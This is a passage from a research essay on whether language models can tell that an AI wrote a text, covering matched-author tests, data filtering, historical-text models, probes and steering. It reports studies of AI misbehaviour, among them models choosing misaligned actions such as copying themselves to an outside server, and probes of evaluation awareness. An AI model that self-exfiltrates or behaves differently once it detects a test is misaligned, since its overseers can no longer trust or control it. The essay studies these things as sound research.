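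However, the model was about as confident when the Llama base model had written the summary, so its answer didn't depend on which network wrote the text. Asvin G. interprets the answer as the model recognizing text it could have produced, a much looser standard than self-location. The model also denied writing its own summaries when the sampling temperature was 2.5 or higher and the text no longer resembled its usual writing.

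Giving the writer a character had a similar effect. The model's ordinary assistant persona claimed the text with probability 0.89 when the same model had written it as a librarian, but only 0.05 when it had written as a pirate. A base model has no default character like the assistant. Even if it could recognise text that resembles its own, it might be unclear which of its many voices should count as the model's.

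Pushing the activations in the model's early layers in a low-entropy direction made it label nearly every summary as its own, including the human ones, and pushing them in the opposite direction made it label almost none as its own. Most of this effect came from the tokens before the summary. So whether a model labels a text as its own can depend heavily on a general state it was in before the text began.

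### Quality, memory and predictability

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether chat models recognise their own text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of the disagreement to differences in how researchers present the texts. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models did better choosing between two texts than judging one, and better when the texts appeared in the user's message than when they appeared as the assistant's earlier replies.

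The main confound was quality, because models tended to claim whichever text they considered better. In the two-text format, differences in how often models preferred their own text accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the variation in recognition accuracy, depending on the task. Many models scored near the maximum against weaker writers and below chance against stronger ones. Some signal of authorship probably remained, since 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance in one format after a statistical adjustment to equal strength. But a chat model's claim that it wrote a text may often reflect little more than a judgment that the text is good.

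A base model could have the opposite bias. The GPT-4 base model's rebukes after slightly incoherent text suggest that poor writing may make a base model more likely to say that an AI wrote the text. According to *impressions from base gpt 4*, the model also often fell into a narrow, repetitive style after text from a chat model and after text from "an uncreative human", so flat prose had this effect whether or not an AI wrote it. An experimenter should therefore have readers rate every passage for coherence and interest without knowing who wrote it, and compare passages with similar ratings.

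Predictability is a separate problem. People generally write more surprising text than models do, but *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) warns that low surprise alone is a poor sign of machine authorship. Some subjects are simply easier to predict than others. Its detector divides a text's average surprise by a measure of how surprising one model's predictions are to another model:

score = surprise of the text / cross-entropy between the two models' predictions.

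The denominator adjusts for how hard the passage is to predict. If the two models were identical, the denominator would be the entropy H, and the score would compare the model's actual surprisal on the passage with its expected surprisal.

Famous passages make a good control because a model that has memorised a speech can predict every word of it, even though a person wrote it. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct passed this check in Asvin G.'s study. Its entropy was very low on Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, but it answered with near certainty that it had not written them, so its answers can't have depended on low entropy alone. If a base model attributes text to an AI more often after a memorised speech, it is probably responding to the speech's predictability.

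The experimenter can also sample the model's own passages at different temperatures while keeping their subject fixed. The author stays the same, but the text becomes more predictable as the temperature falls. If claims that an AI wrote the text become steadily more frequent as the temperature falls, that would suggest a reaction to predictability or repetition, even if every claim were true.

### Checking the details

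An AI-authorship statement sometimes includes details such as the model's name, its developer or the date of its training data. Details that differ between models are worth checking. A base model's training data mostly predate the model's announcement, so the model shouldn't be able to copy such facts about itself. Midtraining dialogues may name the model or its developer, though, so the experimenter should search them first.

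A correct detail can still be luck. Suppose that two base models, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, name OpenAI as the developer in 70 percent of their detailed statements and Meta in 5 percent. The OpenAI model looks fairly well informed and the Meta model badly confused, but both have learned only that people associate language models with OpenAI. Averaging over the two models exposes this:

match with own developer: (70 + 5) / 2 = 37.5 percent

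match with the other's developer: (5 + 70) / 2 = 37.5 percent

Only a positive difference between the two lines would suggest that the details depend on the model making the statement. The bias in the example is realistic. St. Amand and colleagues mention earlier tests in which ten frontier models disproportionately attributed texts to well-known model families, regardless of who wrote the texts.

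The same comparison gave a largely negative result for statements about behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how they would act in nine evaluations, for example how often they would give up a correct answer when a user pushed back. For each evaluation, the paper calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates across situations. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and zero means no relation.

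| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The same model, asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |

The last two rows also come from models that saw the exact questions. A model's description of itself therefore predicted its behaviour no better than its description of AI agents in general, and other models' descriptions of themselves predicted it at least as well. Asking a model about itself did, however, make its answers more flattering.

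The study covers six small to mid-size models, including Llama-3.3-70B, and three larger ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The larger models were no better at describing themselves specifically. The study tests assistants, not base models, and doesn't test statements about authorship. But developers train assistants to talk about themselves, so a base model's accurate-sounding self-description deserves at least as much suspicion as an assistant's.

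Details that the experimenter can change are more informative than fixed ones. If a base model writes that its text was sampled at a high temperature, the experimenter can repeat the run at a low temperature on the same subject and see whether the claim changes. The chat models that Song and colleagues tested failed a similar check. A base model that passed it would be using evidence in the text, but another reader of the same text might do just as well.

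## Training models on little or no text about AI

Swapping the author of a passage shows what a base model responds to, but not where it learned the response. To find that out, an experimenter can train two models with the same size, settings and number of training tokens, but leave AI stories and chatbot transcripts out of one model's data. The experimenter then runs the same authorship tests on both.

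Suppose the ordinary model writes that an AI produced the page in 4 of 1,000 continuations, regardless of who wrote the page, and the other model never does. Then the stories or transcripts caused the statements. A phrase count can't show this, because it finds only what a model could have copied. Comparing an old model such as Pythia with a recent one also gives weaker evidence, because the two differ in size, design and most of their training data.

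### How stories about AI changed a model's choices

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models that come close to this design. They tested whether training on text about misbehaving AIs makes a model misbehave. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on about 50 billion tokens in midtraining.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers want. For example, the AI might copy itself to an outside server. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and from a textbook.

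| Model | Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Ordinary web text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Filtered | The same, without most text about AI | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Misalignment upsampled | Ordinary web text plus about 1 percent stories and articles in which AIs act badly | 51 percent | 40 percent |
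| Alignment upsampled | Ordinary web text plus about 1 percent stories and articles in which AIs act well | 9 percent | 6 percent |

The added documents covered only the situations in the article questions. Only the positive documents also changed the answers to the textbook questions. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 percent don't show a leaning towards misbehaviour. The falls to 31 and 9 percent are large, but Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

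The experiment shows that text about AI changes how a base model plays an AI. It doesn't measure whether the model infers that an AI wrote its context, because every prompt first tells the model that it is an AI. The scores estimate

P(misaligned choice | "you are an AI", situation),

whereas an authorship test needs

P("an AI wrote this" | passage)

for passages by different authors. The first probability can fall from 45 to 9 percent while the second stays the same.

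The result does bear on the tone of AI-authorship statements. If 1 percent of the training data can change an AI character's behavior this much, the menace in the GPT-4 base model's "ominous warnings" could easily come from stories, whatever prompted the model to mention AI.

### What the filter took out

Tice and colleagues filtered with a blocklist, which flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others, so the filtered model was trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. They removed any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". They removed documents with broader words, such as "AI" and "robot", only if they also contained a word from a second group, such as "dangerous", "kills" or "consciousness".

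For an authorship test, this filter is uneven. It drops most articles that quote GPT-2's output and explain what is wrong with it, because they usually name OpenAI, but it can keep a cheerful robot story. The filtered model may therefore have kept part of the trope while losing most of the labelled examples that could teach it what machine text looks like. The comparison also provides little evidence about chatbot convention, because the web text for pretraining came from DCLM, like most of OLMo 2's, and so even the unfiltered model was trained on almost no ChatGPT transcripts at that stage.

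The two models with added documents have a different problem, because language models wrote those documents and all of them are about AI. A model trained on billions of tokens of these documents may learn that machine-like prose tends to be about AI. It could then mention AI more often after a machine-written passage than after a human-written one, without representing who wrote either. The filtered and unfiltered models therefore make a cleaner comparison.

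They are also well matched in ability. After identical post-training, they averaged 0.48 and 0.49 on seven standard benchmarks. Training one of these models cost about $35,000, but Tice and colleagues have released them, so anyone with matched passages could run the authorship tests for far less.

### A filter for the authorship question

A study designed for this purpose would remove a different kind of text from each model's training data. One model would be trained without fiction in which machines discover what they are, one without assistant transcripts, and one without articles about samples of machine text. Adding an unfiltered model for comparison makes four models, which would cost about $140,000 at the same price. Training each of them twice would double the cost but show how much results vary between runs.

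A list of words can't reliably distinguish a robot story from a news report about robots. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed text related to biological threats, combined keyword rules with a classifier trained on expert-labelled documents. A similar classifier could sort text about AI by genre.

Filters can also remove parts of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models by filtering individual tokens. This weakened the models' medical abilities as much as filtering whole documents did, but did less damage to their other abilities. It worked better in larger models, and in the largest, learning about medicine took 7,000 times as much compute. Applied to text about AI, the method might remove the remark "this is output from GPT-2" and leave the sample beside it. Researchers could then separate the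 effect of reading machine text from the effect of reading that a machine wrote it.

Adding text to a model's training takes much less computation than removing it. Tice and colleagues found that documents added in a final billion tokens of training changed the base models' choices more than documents spread through the whole run. An experimenter could therefore take the filtered model, train one copy briefly on robot stories and another on chatbot transcripts, and see which copy starts to generate claims that an AI wrote the page. The robot stories should be ones written by people, so that the model doesn't learn that machine-like prose is about machines.

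Some developers have already produced a rough version of this comparison for other reasons. Economists who test forecasts need models whose training data excludes the outcome, so several groups have trained series of models with a different cutoff for each year. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions one series that runs from 1999 to 2024. The training data for a model with a 2018 cutoff covers robots but not GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019. A 2021 model's data could include articles about the mistakes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and a 2024 model's data could include chatbot transcripts. If the 2021 model were the first to attribute text to an AI more often when the text was machine-written, articles about machine text would be the most likely source. These models are small, however. The largest with yearly cutoffs have only 4 billion parameters, according to Luo and colleagues.

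### A model that stops in 1930

The most thorough way to keep modern AI out of the training data is to use only text from before it existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Its developers also trained a second model, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

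The twin does better on average, though Talkie comes close on basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap in knowledge. But the two models' training texts differ in far more than their coverage of AI, because subject matter, spelling and prose style all changed between 1930 and the web era.

Style alone can change a model's accuracy a lot. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense test in older prose, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. TypewriterLM, their own model with a 1913 cutoff, rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, and Talkie hardly changed. An authorship test on Talkie and its twin should therefore use subjects found in both models' training data, such as recipes, letters and ghost stories, and include each subject in both older and modern prose.

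Some later text got into Talkie's training data despite a filter for anachronisms, so the model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that such leaks can come from modern documents with wrong dates, or from old books with modern introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced a similar leak in TypewriterLM to a volume that the catalogue had dated by the year its long-running series began.

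To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked models about historical events and counted an event as recalled only if the model gave the right year and some other correct detail. Talkie's base model recalled none of 1,025 events from after its cutoff, but this is weak evidence because it recalled only 2.9 percent of 719 earlier events. The chat version gives better evidence, since it recalled 34.5 percent of the earlier events and none of the later ones. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, it still showed knowledge of 0.9 percent of the later events. Even if only one token in a million came from modern documents, Talkie would have trained on 260,000 such tokens, or several hundred pages, and a few of those pages could be about computers.

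Scanning software transcribed most of the old pages that Talkie was trained on, often badly, so Talkie has learned that garbled words are normal in human writing. If the experimenter compares Talkie's output with neatly typed human passages, scanning errors will distinguish the two. The human passages should therefore go through the same scanning software. They should also come from letters or diaries that nobody had digitised, so that Talkie can't have memorised them.

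Luo and colleagues note that another historical model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still writes "Digitized by Google". The model learned the phrase from scanned pages that Google had digitized, and it is false of the text the model generates. A model can evidently reproduce a statement about how a text was made purely by copying, even if it has learned nothing about computers.

The tests should use Talkie's base model. Levine and colleagues first trained the chat version without modern chat transcripts, but later used Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. An earlier, smaller chat version answered in lists after this training.

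### What Talkie says about itself

Nobody appears to have published an authorship test on Talkie, the other historical models or the four models from *Alignment Pretraining*. The closest work is an online experiment, *Who does Talkie say it is?*, in which Breen asks the chat version "Who are you?" with and without changes to the activity of single neurons. Without changes, Talkie usually answers as a historical person or names a profession. With them, its answers include a departed spirit and a water-hen.

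Breen warns that strong changes can push the network outside its normal range, and treats a surprising answer as something to follow up, not as evidence of a stable identity. The question is also about what Talkie is, not about who wrote a text, so Talkie could answer that it is a clergyman and still be able to tell machine-written text from human-written text.

A user's exchange with Talkie, *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, has the same limitation. Talkie replied that it was a man born in Virginia in 1856 who had gone to Princeton and studied law. These details fit Woodrow Wilson, but others don't, so the model probably assembled a plausible life from biographies. In any case, the request for "human terms" invited a human answer.

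### Machines and spirits before 1931

Training only on old text doesn't entirely remove the trope of the lifelike machine. *Sublime Dreams of Living Machines* (Kang, 2011) traces the idea from antiquity onwards. Medieval legends told of a speaking head that could prophesy. In the 1730s, Jacques de Vaucanson started a craze for automata by exhibiting two mechanical musicians and a duck that appeared to eat and defecate. The First World War brought fears of machines rising against humanity. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which is probably in Talkie's training data but, barring leaks, not in TypewriterLM's.

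Two older traditions come closer to a statement about authorship. In spirit writing, a medium holds the pen and claims that a dead person is composing the words. A model could use this convention to write that "no living hand" produced a page. Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) describes a machine that writes. Students at the academy of Lagado turn handles on a frame full of words, and scribes copy down any phrases that make sense. The aim is to produce books without talent or study.

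So if Talkie attributed a page to a spirit or an engine, it could still be imitating a trope, and the experimenter would again have to check whether it did this more often after machine text. Comparing models with different cutoffs could help trace where the attribution came from. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes Ranke-4B, a set of 4-billion-parameter models whose cutoffs run from 1913 to 1946, a period in which stories about robots became common.

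### When the concept is missing

The main difficulty with all these models is that removing AI tropes from the training text may also remove the concept a model needs to correctly identify an AI as the author. A model trained on no text about language models can't write that one produced the page, even if it detects that something is wrong with the prose.

Three things have to happen before the statement appears. The model's predictions must respond to some trace of machine writing, the model must connect that trace with a machine author, and the text must give it an occasion to say so. Suppose these happen with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.04, each given the one before:

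0.2 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.004, or 4 in 1,000 continuations.

If filtering reduces the middle number to zero, the statements disappear, even though the model detects the traces as often as before. They would also disappear if the model had been copying them from stories that the filter removed, so their absence is consistent with both explanations.

A model may also produce no reports of AI authorship because it isn't capable enough. On the original version of the common-sense test, Talkie scored 49.8 percent, about the same as the largest version of GPT-2, which scored 48.8. Most of the interesting reports about authorship come from the base version of GPT-4, a far more capable model. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a historical model at the level of GPT-3, which would make a better test.

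A model without the concept of a language model might attribute strange text to a careless printer, a fever, a madman or a spirit. An experimenter can still learn something by counting these explanations. If the model gives them more often after machine-written text than after equally strange human text, it is responding to the passage's origin and explaining it with the concepts it has.

### A proposed remedy

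The following is a proposal, which nobody appears to have tried. The experimenter supplies the missing concept in the prompt and then varies who wrote the passage. For Talkie, the prompt might begin:

> The works at Leeds has an engine that has taken in the print of many books. It makes a page one word at a time, choosing each word according to the words before it. The works also employs a clerk, Mr Hale, who writes pages of the same kind.

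A passage follows, and then the words "The page above is the work of". The experimenter records the probabilities the model assigns to "the engine" and "Mr Hale".

The description should be neutral. It shouldn't mention the engine's mistakes, because the model could then match the passage against a list of symptoms. It also shouldn't suggest that the engine thinks, wakes up or deceives anyone, which would bring back the trope. The word "computer" is unsuitable for Talkie, since in 1930 it usually meant a person who did calculations. The order of the engine and the clerk should vary between prompts.

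Naming the engine makes the model more likely to mention it after any passage. As with the different frames, the only relevant evidence is therefore how much the odds of a mention change between human and machine text.

Two checks would make the results easier to interpret. The first replaces the engine with a second clerk who writes only about ships, and uses a passage about ships. If the model doesn't name that clerk, it can't use this kind of description, so its failure to recognise the engine's work is uninformative. The second replaces the engine with a medium who takes dictation from spirits. If machine text also makes the model name the medium more often, the model may just be assigning odd text to the oddest author available.

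Supplying the concept also means that a positive result shows only that the model can connect machine text with a description of how such text arises, not that it would have thought of a machine author unaided. To test for self-location, the experimenter would add passages by another model, though a negative result on that test would be unsurprising given the results for ordinary base models.

The table gives the main outcomes for a matched pair, assuming that the model trained without text about AI never mentions a machine author until the prompt describes one. "More often" and "equally often" compare machine text with human text of the same genre and strangeness.

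| Ordinary model, no description | Model without text about AI, engine described | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Says an AI wrote the page more often after machine text | Names the engine more often after machine text | Authorship inference, for which text about AI supplied the concept but not the ability to tell the texts apart |
| Says so more often after machine text | Names the engine equally often, but passes the ship check | The ordinary model probably learned to recognise machine text from text about AI |
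| Says so equally often | Names the engine equally often, but passes the ship check | Imitation of stories or transcripts |
| Says so equally often | Names the engine more often after machine text | Imitation in the ordinary model's statements, though it may also be able to tell the texts apart if given the description |
| Either result | Names both the engine and the medium more often after machine text | Sensitivity to machine text, but no clear sign that the model connects it with a machine |
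| Either result | Fails the ship check | Nothing about authorship, because the model can't use the description |

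## Looking for the inference inside the model

A model that has never read about language models could react to machine-written text without ever writing that a machine produced it. The reaction might still show in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads each token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a property of the text from these activations. They can also change the activations while keeping the text the same and see whether the model continues it differently.

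### Building an authorship probe

For each token, a medium-sized language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. The probe's input is this list at one layer and one token, written as a vector h.

The matched human and model-written pages from the author-swap test can serve as the passages. The experimenter runs each page through the base model without asking about authorship and saves h at every layer. Ending every page with the same token, such as a paragraph break, and saving h there helps keep a probe from learning to rely on the last word. The training and test pages should have different subjects, so that the probe can't score well by remembering a subject.

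A linear probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(machine | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probability is high for machine text and low for human text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the multi-category version, softmax(Wh + b), to predict words a model will write later. It also tests the probes on ordinary text, where no planning is expected, and compares them with guesses based on word frequency alone.

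Another method finds a direction by simple averaging:

v = (mean h for machine text − mean h for human text) / length of that difference

Dividing by the length gives v a length of 1. For a new page, v · h measures how far its activations lie along the machine direction. This is cruder than a trained probe, which can use any cue that separates the training pages but can therefore also pick up accidental ones.

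With dozens of layers to test, some probes will do well by luck. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for a model's internal distinction between testing and real use. It built 480 mean-difference probes, one for each pairing of 80 layers with six datasets, and kept the best one from each dataset. The final score then has to come from texts not used in that selection. The paper also compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only a prompt's length or its special tokens. An authorship probe needs these comparisons too, plus one with a classifier that uses only word counts, since Laubrock found that such classifiers did at least as well as those using activations.

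### Separating authorship from theme

The experimenter then trains another probe to recognise AI-themed fiction, using only human-written stories, half about AI and half about other things. The authorship probe's training pages are all on neutral subjects. The experimenter then tests each probe on the kind of text the other was trained on.

| Test text | Authorship probe should answer | Fiction probe should answer |
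|---|---|---|
| Ghost story by a person | Human | Not AI-themed |
| Robot story by a person | Human | AI-themed |
| Ghost story by a model | Machine | Not AI-themed |
| Robot story by a model | Machine | AI-themed |

Suppose the authorship probe labels 5 percent of the human-written ghost stories as machine-written, but 60 percent of the human-written robot stories. The probe is then responding partly to the theme. Steering along its direction might produce statements of AI authorship just by making the text more about machines. The experimenter can subtract the part of the authorship direction that lies along the fiction direction and test what is left.

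Research on evaluation awareness shows that a probe can easily pick up the wrong property. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes trained in the standard way mostly tracked the layout of benchmark questions, and failed when the researchers applied that layout to other prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe more carefully, from 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task and matched in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording that suggested a test or real use. A probe built this way could still be responding to a word like "benchmark".

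An authorship probe can't avoid this problem completely. Identical texts produce identical activations whoever wrote them, so the probe must respond to some feature of the prose. The tests can show whether that feature is common to machine writing across genres and models, or specific to one theme, layout or writer.

### Altering the activations

To steer a model, the experimenter adds the direction to its activations while it reads or writes:

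h′ = h + c · v

The number c sets the strength. To remove the direction, the experimenter subtracts whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Steering shows that a direction can produce the statement, while removing the direction tests whether the model normally relies on it. In the earlier example, the model wrote that an AI was the author after 2 percent of neutral human pages and 6 percent of its own pages. The table shows some possible results of removing each direction from that model.

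| Direction removed | Rate after human pages | Rate after machine pages | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 percent | 6 percent | The statement carries some information about who wrote the page |
| Authorship | 2 percent | 2 percent | The model uses this direction to decide when to make the statement |
| Authorship | 2 percent | 6 percent | The model doesn't use this direction, or has the same information elsewhere |
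| AI-themed fiction | 0.5 percent | 1.5 percent | Fiction makes the statement more common, but who wrote the page still matters |

A large enough change in any direction will damage the model's writing, so the experimenter should repeat each test with equally large changes in random directions. The probability of the control sentence "a retired teacher wrote this page" should also stay about the same.

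### A "self" vector in a chat model

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) carried out many of these steps on a chat model and its base version. Their texts came from four datasets of about 1,000 items each. Three contained summaries or short answers based on news and Wikipedia articles, and the fourth contained continuations of existing texts.

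In the paired task, the model saw one text of its own and one by a person or another model, and had to pick its own. It saw each pair twice, in both orders. In three datasets, the chat model could pick its own text even when the other text was by another model, but its texts were often longer, and it was using their length. When Ackerman and Panickssery cut all the texts to the same length, the chat model could still tell its own texts from human ones, but lost most or all of its ability to tell them from other chat models' texts.

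In the single-text task, the model saw one text and answered whether it had written that text. The score is the share of cases in which "yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after a person's, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| News highlights | 57.2 percent | 50.0 percent |
| One-sentence news summaries | 61.0 percent | 50.3 percent |
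| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3 percent | 49.5 percent |
| Continuations | 65.8 percent | 48.5 percent |

The chat model scored clearly above chance in every dataset except the Wikipedia one. The base model never beat chance on this task, and it failed the paired task too. Before the texts were made the same length, its answers tracked length in two of the datasets, but in the wrong direction: it attributed the longer texts to someone else when they were its own. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned during post-training what its own writing is like. Predictability doesn't seem to explain its success. Its own texts were easier for it to predict than human ones in all four datasets, but this had little relation to its answers.

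To find a direction for self-recognition, they used 290 pairs of texts in which the chat model had correctly identified its own text as its own and the human text as not its own. They took the mean difference in activations between the two, then removed the parts that merely corresponded to answering "A" or "B", "yes" or "no", or "I" or "he". The most effective version came from layer 16, about halfway through the network.

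Steering with this vector at the best settings made the model claim every text or deny every text, regardless of who wrote it. Without steering, the model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist. With steering, it said, "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the vector cut the rate at which the model claimed texts from about 50 percent to under 30 percent without affecting unrelated tasks, so the model seems to use this direction.

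They also added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the answer. The model then became more likely to claim that text as its own, even in the paired task, where it had to answer with a text's number. This is good evidence that the vector affects how the model reads a text as well as which words it says. But removing the vector from the text had only a small effect, lowering the model's confidence in the right answer in 53 to 58 percent of trials, so the model must also rely on other cues.

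What the vector represents is less clear. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. Steering could also make the model say it was Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. The vector therefore seems to combine the assistant's usual style with a general tendency to answer "me".

In the base model, the vector also responded more to the chat model's texts than to human ones, but its strength was unrelated to the base model's answers, and removing it had no effect. A probe along this direction would have detected the chat model's writing in activations that the base model wasn't using to answer the question.

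Later work supports a narrower reading of the chat model's success. The tests on Llama-3.1-70B showed that a chat model may claim its base model's summaries almost as confidently as its own, and other studies found that models tend to claim whichever text they judge to be better. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that a chat model's low entropy on its own text and its explicit reports depend on different mechanisms, which fits the weak role of predictability.

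### Directions built from the statements themselves

In each of the 290 pairs Ackerman and Panickssery chose, the model correctly claimed the text it had written and disowned the other. The average difference between the two groups of texts could therefore reflect who wrote the text, what the model was about to answer, or both. Separating these explanations requires pairs in which the model gave the same answer to both texts, such as when it claimed both equally but wrote only one.

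The problem is worse when researchers build a direction entirely from a model's statements. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) did this for consciousness in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They took 3,096 prompts and responses, collected by other researchers, in which the response affirmed or denied the model's own consciousness. They calculated a mean-difference direction from most of these and added it to the activations of three small chat models. The models' average rating of their own mind rose from 2.17 to 7.04 on a scale from 0 to 10.

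Šekrst objects that this direction encodes the tendency to produce one kind of self-report rather than the other. Adding the direction shows that the report depends on the representation that leads up to it, but not that the report depends on the state it describes. The result is even less surprising because Kim and colleagues chose the layer and strength partly by how much these raised the models' scores on a separate set of questions about self-consciousness, so some rise in self-attribution was almost guaranteed.

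This objection doesn't undermine the main finding of Kim and colleagues, who studied what else changes when a model claims to be conscious and left open whether it is. The same direction raised the average rating for the minds of technological objects from 1.88 to 6.82 and increased belief in God and the supernatural. The models also rated other chatbots' minds about as highly as their own in every condition, so even this "consciousness vector" may not be specific to the model.

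The same mistake would be easy to make with AI-authorship statements. Suppose a researcher collects pages that end with "a language model wrote this" and others that end with "a retired teacher wrote this", then takes the difference between the model's activations on the two sets. Steering along that difference would probably make the model attribute more pages to a language model, even if it had learned the sentence entirely from science fiction.

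Šekrst's provenance requirement rules out a direction derived from the model's reports, because researchers have to identify the state independently of those reports. An experimenter can meet this requirement by sorting the pages by their known authors before the model generates any statements about them. The direction is then based on who wrote the pages, and its effect on the model's statements is a separate result that the method doesn't guarantee.

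### Deception and role-play features

Researchers can also identify internal features without choosing a contrast beforehand, by using a sparse autoencoder. It breaks a model's activations into many separate features, which researchers label by the texts that activate them. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used such features in Llama 3.3 70B that were labeled as related to deception and role-play.

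They first told the model to keep its attention on its own focus, without mentioning consciousness, and then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. It answered yes in 96 percent of 50 trials when they suppressed several of the features at once, and in 16 percent when they amplified the features. When the prompts left out the self-focus instruction, neither change produced any claims of experience.

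Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying the role-play features should have made the claims more common. They suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. As evidence, they report that the model truthfully answered 44 percent of questions about common misconceptions when the features were suppressed and 20 percent when they were amplified.

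One competing explanation is that developers train chat models to deny being conscious, and suppressing the features weakens the effects of that training. Berg and colleagues reply that suppressing them didn't make the model noticeably more willing to produce violent or otherwise discouraged content. That counts against a general weakening of the training's effects, though they accept that a partial one is possible.

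They also raise the possibility, which Šekrst thinks is correct, that the model imitates the way people describe their experiences without representing this as a performance. Suppressing role-play features would then leave the imitation intact. The drop to 16 percent doesn't rule this out, because amplifying deception might push the model away from whatever it would otherwise answer.

This matters for base models because continuing text is all they were trained to do. Even if suppressing role-play features in a base model left its AI-authorship statements unchanged, the model could still be copying a robot story. Berg and colleagues identified their features independently of the consciousness claims, but the features don't represent the state the claims describe. For an AI-authorship statement, the relevant state is the model's representation of who wrote the text.

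### Planting a state and asking about it

The concept-injection experiments in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* come closer to the required test because the experimenter chooses the internal state. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector while it answered. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

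Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. The injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions. Šekrst accepts this as a real, though narrow and unreliable, case of a report depending on an independently identified state.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to authorship. Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" after an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations from before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Adding the vector afterwards didn't have a similar effect. A model's claim to have produced a word can therefore depend on its earlier internal state, and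 researchers can make the claim false by altering that state.

Even these results may not show that a model monitors its own states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that only detected something odd would pass. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without editing its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after instructions that explained the difference. The study didn't test the Claude models from Lindsey's experiments, but the same confusion could affect authorship tests. A model that detects something odd about a page might attribute it to an AI regardless of who wrote it, which is another reason to include equally strange human pages.

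### What base models lack

The base models in Lindsey's study often reported injections that hadn't happened, and none of them had a success rate higher than its false-alarm rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same in a larger set of tests on open models. Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter base model reported an injection in 42.3 percent of trials without one. When there was an injection, it reported one in about 40 to 42 percent of trials at every strength except the highest.

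The ability to detect injections seems to come from preference training, the part of post-training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. OLMo-3.1-32B couldn't detect injections as a base model or after training on example dialogues, but it could after preference training. Giving a base model preference training without the dialogues also produced some ability. In the Gemma chat model, the paper traced detection to features that normally promote the answer "no" and that become less active when an injection is present. The most important of these features responded much more weakly in the base model.

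A feature found in a chat model may therefore be missing or inactive in its base model. Researchers who want to explain a base model's AI-authorship statements have to train their probes on that model's activations. They also can't assume that a direction has the same effect in both models, as the "self" vector showed.

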